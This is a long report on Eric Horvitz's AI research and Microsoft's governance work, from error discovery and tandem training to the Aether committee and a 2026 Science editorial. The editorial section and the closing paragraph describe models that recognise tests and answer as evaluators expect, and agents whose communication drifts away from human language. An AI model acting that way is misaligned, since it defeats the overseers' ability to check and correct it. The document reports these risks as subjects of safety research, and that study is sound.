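Mistakes that a model makes with high confidence are called unknown unknowns. Horvitz's Tesla probably made one when it turned into oncoming traffic, since it gave no warning. Drivers can't prepare for such mistakes as they can when a car reports that it is uncertain.

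*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) showed how such errors can arise. If someone trains a model to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and only white or brown cats, colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Kamar gave a more serious example in a Microsoft Research podcast interview, *Life at the Intersection of AI and Society with Dr. Ece Kamar* (2018). A face recognition system may fail on people with dark skin because its training data contained too few of them.

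Checking every confident prediction by hand would take too long. Nine months before Microsoft announced MSR AI, Lakkaraju, Horvitz and colleagues published a method for searching for the errors among them. Their program first sorts confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence, and gives each group a short description, such as "white animals". It can then ask a person for the true answer a limited number of times.

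The program checks one case from each group. After that, it always picks the group with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus for uncertainty. Finding an error scores 1, minus an amount for the person's time. The bonus is large for groups that the program has rarely checked, which keeps it from dropping a group after one unlucky draw. As fewer errors remain to be found in a group, the average score there falls and the program moves to another group.

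The search doesn't need access to the model's inner workings or training data, so an outsider could use it on a commercial product. It works only if the model's confident errors cluster and the available features describe those clusters. If the errors were scattered at random, the search would do no better than checking cases blindly. It can also find only errors that are among the cases it searches, so those cases must include some white dogs.

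Engineers want to find an AI system's errors and the conditions that produce them. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz worked on this in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), while MSR AI was active. According to *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), their system, Pandora, takes groups of data described by people and by machines and builds a decision tree from them, which is a branching series of simple questions. A hypothetical branch might show that a captioning program usually fails when an image is dark and contains several people.

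Pandora continued the team's study of how errors pass between components. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Pandora could predict types of error from the inputs to each component and from small errors that add up to a failure. But it depends on the grouping being meaningful, and it analyses data that the developers already have. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* recommended collecting reports from users to find failures that appear in neither the training data nor the test data. This is sensible, but users can report a failure only after it has happened.

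### Whether people still add anything

Kamar told Microsoft Research in 2018 that machines were good at recognising patterns and working at scale, while people had common sense and creativity. She also called humans "the real deal" in tasks such as computer vision and face recognition. Such lists go out of date quickly, and by 2026 MAI-DxO was diagnosing difficult cases far more accurately than physicians with reference works.

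People can complement a model that is more accurate on average if they are right in some cases where it is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a model makes 10 errors and a doctor makes 30, including 4 cases that both get wrong. The doctor is right in 6 of the 10 cases the model gets wrong, so a team that always knew whom to believe would make only 4 errors. But in 26 other cases, the model is right and the doctor is wrong. A doctor who can't tell those 6 cases from the 26 should defer to the model every time, and so adds nothing to its accuracy.

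As models improve, people will tend to be right in a smaller share of their disagreements with them, and recognising those cases becomes both harder and more important. Results were mixed even with weaker models. Wilder and colleagues cited earlier studies, some of them in medicine, in which a person and a model together did better than either alone, and others in which researchers had trouble getting any benefit from combining the two. Kamar had worked with other colleagues on one of the disappointing studies, which was about predicting whether offenders would reoffend.

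The finding that joint training helps simple models most is about how to train the model. Both methods in the comparison could consult a person, so the result doesn't show how much the person contributes or whether people will become unnecessary. Wilder and colleagues gave as one reason to consult people that they can have information the model lacks. A doctor in the room, for example, may see something that nobody typed into the system. Complementarity will probably last longest in work like this and fade sooner where the model has all the relevant facts. Horvitz is still pursuing the medical side of the question, and lists among his newer work a paper in *Nature Digital Medicine* on collaborative workflows for clinicians and AI.

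### Keeping strong models intelligible

People also work with AI systems to check them, which matters more as the systems improve. A person who cannot follow a model's reasoning is unlikely to catch its mistakes, a concern Horvitz also took up in a 2026 editorial in *Science*. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with Kamar, proposed a way to keep strong models understandable to weaker partners.

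It is difficult to specify to a model exactly what counts as understandable, so the researchers used a practical test. A strong "senior" model's work counts as intelligible if a weaker "junior" model can take over partway through without ruining the solution. In training, the two models write each answer together, and a virtual coin toss picks which one writes each word. The senior learns from the answers that turn out correct, while the junior stays fixed. If the junior can't follow the senior's text, fewer answers are correct, so training pushes the senior towards text that the junior can continue.

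West and colleagues tried this on school-level maths problems with versions of Llama 2, a small and fairly old model. The senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the junior did not use. The share of the senior's answers containing the notation fell from 99% before tandem training to zero after 20 rounds of updates. The same training without a junior left the share at 99%, which is good evidence that the partnership caused the change. When the junior worked in another language, such as German or Bulgarian, the senior switched to it.

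The senior became less accurate during tandem training. Working alone, it solved 39% of the test problems before the training and 33% once the notation had disappeared, compared with 24% for the junior. The senior's accuracy then fell further. The researchers blamed their simple learning method, which discarded failed answers and so favoured easy problems. A refined version avoided most of the loss.

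*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a newer model and competition maths. West and Anderson were co-authors, but Horvitz was not. The junior was a copy of the senior, frozen before training. The researchers gave each model four attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Training method | Solved alone | Solved when alternating steps with the junior |
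|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% |

The tandem-trained model lost almost nothing when it shared the work, and was about as good alone. Its advantage in shared work is only 2.3 percentage points, about equal to the standard error on each figure. Still, the junior could predict the tandem-trained model's wording more easily, which also suggests an advantage. Jiao and colleagues compared this with a simpler remedy, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty also made the wording easier to predict, but the model then solved only 50.2% of the problems alone.

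Neither experiment shows that the junior understood anything. As Jiao and colleagues pointed out, a pair can succeed because one partner corrects the other's errors, or because the junior partly solves the problem itself. Dropping an odd notation is also much easier than making an advanced proof clear to a person who could not have found it.

Both studies used a model as the weaker partner, so they provide no direct evidence about people. Jiao and colleagues want to train with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but they think language models cannot yet imitate people at those levels well enough.

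## Concern with AI's effects on society, from the 2009 Asilomar meeting to 2026

An AI system that works well with its user can still do harm if the user wants to deceive voters or break into a bank. Horvitz organised a study of such dangers in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He asked a panel of researchers where AI might lead in the long term and what could go wrong.

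### From Asilomar to a hundred-year study

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The participants worked in three groups, on long-term control, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, cautioned against taking the comparison between the two meetings too far. The biologists had met after a sudden advance, during a moratorium on some of their own research, while AI researchers were often disappointed by their field's progress.

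The panel considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its members were generally sceptical that this would happen, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group on control suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the members were so confident, which is a serious weakness in a report meant partly to reassure people. The panel still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave.

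The panel worried more about nearer dangers. One was malware that would learn about its victims over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack at the time, but the panel wanted work on defences to start before one occurred.

In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had seen no great urgency. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Selman's 2017 statement to Quartz that the meeting "led to this new field called AI safety" gives the meeting too much credit.

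Horvitz thought a single meeting could not settle many of the panel's questions. In 2014 he proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford agreed to host. Quartz reported that he funded it himself. Under the plan in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a standing committee recruits a panel every five years to spend a year assessing AI's effects on people and society and then publish its recommendations. The plan also includes a public archive of the reports, so that later panels can check how well earlier ones predicted AI's progress.

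His memo proposed 18 topics, from warfare to consciousness. He asked what would happen to democracy when AI systems could learn to change people's votes by stealth. He also asked how loss of control might happen and what research would make it less likely, and he wrote that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." But he expected delays in adopting AI to remain the bigger problem. Hospitals were slow to use AI methods that already worked, and he believed patients were dying as a result.

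### Rehearsing the worst cases

In February 2017, five months before Microsoft announced MSR AI, Horvitz helped run a workshop on AI disasters at Arizona State University. He organised it with the physicist Lawrence Krauss and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*. TechCentral reported that Tallinn and Elon Musk paid for the workshop and that about 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists took part.

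Participants had to propose disasters that might happen in 5 to 25 years, using technology that existed or seemed possible. In Microsoft Research's podcast interview *AI and Our Future With Machines with Dr. Eric Horvitz* (2017), Horvitz said they also had to write down every step leading to the disaster and whether the damage would be permanent. For each of six scenarios, a red team then played the attackers and a blue team tried to stop them.

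Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the session on a cyberweapon that hides itself, resists removal and spreads beyond its target. The blue team argued that such a weapon would need so much computing power and communication that defenders would notice it. The red team answered that attackers could hide this activity behind something harmless, such as an addictive video game. John Launchbury of DARPA, the US defence research agency, thought the blue team had not done well.

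The format turned vague fears into claims that experts could dispute, but it could not show how likely any of the disasters were, because the organisers had asked for worst cases. CSER gained some practical ideas, including further work on the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, and new rules for automated finance and healthcare.

Horvitz had also helped found the Partnership on AI, which brought Microsoft together with Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple. Its board included people from outside the industry, such as Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. The Partnership quoted him on working "arm-in-arm on best practices" in areas such as privacy, bias and safety. These practices would matter only if companies followed them, so he still needed a way to influence decisions inside Microsoft.

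### How a product reaches Aether

In response to concern about AI's effects on society, Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded the Aether Committee in 2016, the year before Microsoft announced it, according to *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website. Its members came from every division of the company and included specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy. By April 2019 it involved more than 100 employees, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019). Google had just appointed an outside advisory board and disbanded it a week later amid protests. Aether's members could study Microsoft's unreleased products, but they were advising their own employer.

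In its first year, an Aether working group wrote a test for deciding which products needed special review before release. A product counts as a "sensitive use" if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- seriously injuring someone, physically or psychologically
- affecting someone's legal position or access to things such as credit, housing, jobs or healthcare
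- restricting someone's human rights

A program that ranks applicants for flats would therefore need a review, even if nobody meant it to discriminate. Reviewers examine the product, compare it with earlier cases and write guidance for the team building it. When Aether ran this process, the working group took difficult cases to the full committee. The committee took any remaining questions to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

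Aether therefore advised the leaders, who made the decisions. In 2019 Microsoft transferred the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, which also oversees the company's internal standard for AI products. The office's head, Natasha Crampton, called it "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* ITPro wrote that Aether's limited ability to bring about change had soon become clear.

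### What MSR AI took from these concerns

Aether and MSR AI launched on the same day under the same leader, but that alone does not show that one influenced the other. The lab belonged to Microsoft Research, whereas Aether was to report directly to chief executive Satya Nadella, according to TechCentral. In his post about the Faculty Summit, Horvitz described the lab first and later introduced Aether as something "beyond our research".

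The 2009 Asilomar panel recommended systems that complement people, explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and pass control smoothly to a person. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz asked whether a system could recognise that it didn't know enough to act, and ask for help. The lab's researchers worked on these problems, including unknown unknowns, and Microsoft gave their guidelines for human-AI interaction to its product teams. Horvitz connected this research with Aether in an April 2018 lecture, where he discussed both Aether and the search for AI's blind spots.

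Horvitz had been writing about cooperation between people and machines since the 1990s, so he probably brought these interests to the 2009 Asilomar panel, which he co-chaired. The lab's reported research subjects were mostly technical. Concern about AI's effects on society seems to have strengthened the lab's work on errors and collaboration, but there is little sign that it made elections, employment or warfare major subjects.

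### Whether Aether had teeth

In the same 2018 lecture, at Carnegie Mellon University, Horvitz said that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off" because of its work. Other customers had to accept limits, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition. When GeekWire asked about this, Microsoft sent a statement about Aether's purpose that gave no details of the sales. CIO Dive reported that the refusals concerned potential customers, so Microsoft may have turned down new business without ending any existing contract.

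This is useful evidence because companies rarely volunteer that they have turned down sales. But the claim comes from the committee's own chair, and without the customers' names or the value of the sales, outsiders cannot judge how much business Microsoft gave up.

In February 2019, Microsoft employees published an open letter against a contract to supply the US Army with HoloLens headsets. They complained that Aether's reviews were opaque to staff and too weak to prevent weapons work. Nadella defended the contract, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments. Two months later, Smith said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California law enforcement agency because of the risk to human rights. Microsoft's leaders were evidently willing to refuse some customers, but it is unclear what Aether advised in either case.

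In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. Fortune (2023) called the news a worrying signal and quoted Microsoft's reply that its product teams now had their own people responsible for this work. In *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts* (Mathews, 2023), Horvitz said the team was a small group of designers, "quite peripheral" to the main effort, and that more than 120 people had worked on the safety of Bing's new chatbot and related products. A spokeswoman said the layoffs had affected fewer than 10 people. Microsoft put its responsible-AI staff at nearly 350 in an article carried by the Asian Development Bank.

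These figures contradict the charge that Microsoft had abandoned the work. They don't show whether the remaining staff could delay a launch, which mattered more while Microsoft was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. The cut is only weak evidence about Aether, a separate body that survived it.

Aether still exists and now concentrates on new problems. Its "Laser" studies bring together experts from across the company for weeks or months to examine a technology that could be disruptive. One team studied GPT-4 and another studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They advised the product teams months before general release. Horvitz's website does not describe any case of such a study stopping a launch.

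### Provenance and biosecurity

In January 2019, Horvitz showed recent deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, to Tony Hall, then head of the BBC. Horvitz recalled that Hall "had to sit down". Aether then began a project on media provenance, meaning reliable information about where a picture or recording came from. Horvitz became Chief Scientific Officer a year later and has continued the work in that post. People outside Microsoft use some of what the project produced.

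With this method, a camera or publisher attaches a cryptographic seal to a file, and a viewer's software can check whether anyone has changed the file since. The method is not designed to detect fakes. Microsoft developed the idea with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The New York Times*, then helped found a wider coalition that now has more than 100 member companies and maintains a standard called Content Credentials.

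A valid seal shows where a video came from, but the video may still mislead. A missing seal proves little, because plenty of genuine footage has none. In a February 2026 talk, Horvitz also discussed how people might misuse verification tools to cast doubt on genuine footage, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). He wanted researchers to attack the method, much as the red teams had done in Arizona.

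His biosecurity work followed the same approach. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In the Paraphrase Project, which Horvitz lists among his recent work in *Science*, researchers looked for gaps that AI could open in this screening. In 2025 they published an account of the gaps and their repair. Because the researchers helped with the repair, the project is a good example of a response to the misuse that the 2009 panel feared.

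### From reassurance to a narrowing window

In January 2015, Horvitz said of the fear that people would lose control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," according to BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He expected people to be careful about how they introduced the technology. The danger he acknowledged was to privacy, because AI could infer so much from scattered personal data.

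By the end of 2017, Horvitz sounded more sympathetic to people worried about AI. When the Microsoft Research podcast asked him about people who said AI was "summoning the demon", he said he knew where such comments came from. He argued that much of the work needed to make current systems safe would also help with superintelligent ones. This is plausible for work on testing and reliability, but less convincing for methods that depend on a person noticing a mistake, since a superintelligent system might make mistakes that nobody could recognise.

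In March 2023, more than 20,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Horvitz told Mathews that he respected the signatories but thought their request was ill-defined and perhaps unworkable. He preferred to "jump in, as opposed to pause", with more research and regulation. He was most concerned about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation, and least concerned about machines outwitting humanity.

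A month later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The two positions can be reconciled. In terms of expected utility, an unlikely outcome can deserve a lot of attention if it is bad enough. The statement also didn't specify how extinction might happen, so someone who worried mainly about human misuse could sign it.

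His view of regulation has changed less. In 2018 he could imagine a body like the US Food and Drug Administration overseeing AI, and in 2023 he wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he said that regulation "can speed us up done properly". He used the words "hold us back" to describe what opponents of regulation say. The first version of The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* reported that he had said this about the ban itself, and the newspaper corrected the error three days later.

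Even the corrected remarks seemed at odds with reports that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban. A month earlier, Smith had given measured support to "giving the country time" before regulating, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft told the Guardian that it wanted federal rules on the safety of the most advanced models to override state ones, while leaving states free to act in their traditional areas. That position is compatible with Horvitz's remarks, because he defended regulation in general and did not say which level of government should regulate.

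His most serious warning came in June 2026, when he and Robert West, a co-author of the tandem-training paper, published "A narrowing window to understand AI" in *Science*. Horvitz had already written in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than an understanding of the principles behind them. The editorial argued that this gap could become permanent. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* described several ways in which this could happen:

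| What Horvitz and West feared | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| AI systems improve other AI systems in cycles too fast and complex for people to follow | Make systems that help build AI also produce explanations that people can examine |
| AI agents communicate in ways that drift from human language and reasoning | Study groups of agents closely and encourage forms of communication that people can understand |
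| Models recognise tests and give the answers that evaluators expect | Add tests that resemble real use more closely |

They also warned that AI agents that stay with people for long periods could learn those people's fears and need to belong. The agents would then understand people better while people understood the agents less. Their last warning was that people might "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". The technical proposals do little to address this danger, because explanations help only people who want to read them.

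Horvitz's view of whether AI can improve AI has clearly changed. The 2009 panel doubted that computers would design ever more intelligent computers, but in 2026 he and West wrote that "AI systems are now designed and refined by AI systems". This falls short of the explosion that the panel discussed, but it is how such an explosion would begin. Otherwise, mostly his emphasis has changed. He now says more about people losing control of AI through neglect, and he still recommends research, testing and human involvement. He also remains optimistic. At Stanford in February 2026, he predicted that AI breakthroughs would lead to cures or long-term treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's within the current generation's lifetime.

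### Too calm or too alarmed

Some people have long thought that Horvitz is too calm about AI. Krauss said that more pessimistic backers of the Arizona workshop found Horvitz's outlook too positive. The Robot Report noted that Bill Gates, in the same week as Horvitz's 2015 remarks, said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned about superintelligence. At a June 2025 seminar where Horvitz also spoke, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked why anyone would allow the release of a technology whose creators put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 30%.

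Russell's question points to a disagreement over when to release a system. Horvitz told Mathews that one of the best tests of a complex system was a limited release into the open world, where users find failures that its developers missed. This works well when a company can correct the failure afterwards, as Microsoft could when its Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations. It is a bad way to discover a failure that nobody can reverse, so Horvitz's approach is safe only if he is right that early failures will be small.

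Others think such warnings go too far. In June 2023, only weeks after Horvitz signed the statement on extinction, Smith said that AI was not an existential threat to humanity (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). Horvitz once shared some of this skepticism, and asked in his 2014 memo whether premature fear might slow valuable research.

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are safe enough. A sceptic could also object that people can use AI in the same way, without fully understanding it. Horvitz and West accepted part of this, since they argued that even partial understanding is useful and did not ask people to follow every parameter. But AI models, unlike drugs, may be able to recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If they can, good test results are weaker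 evidence of safety, and understanding how the models work becomes more important.
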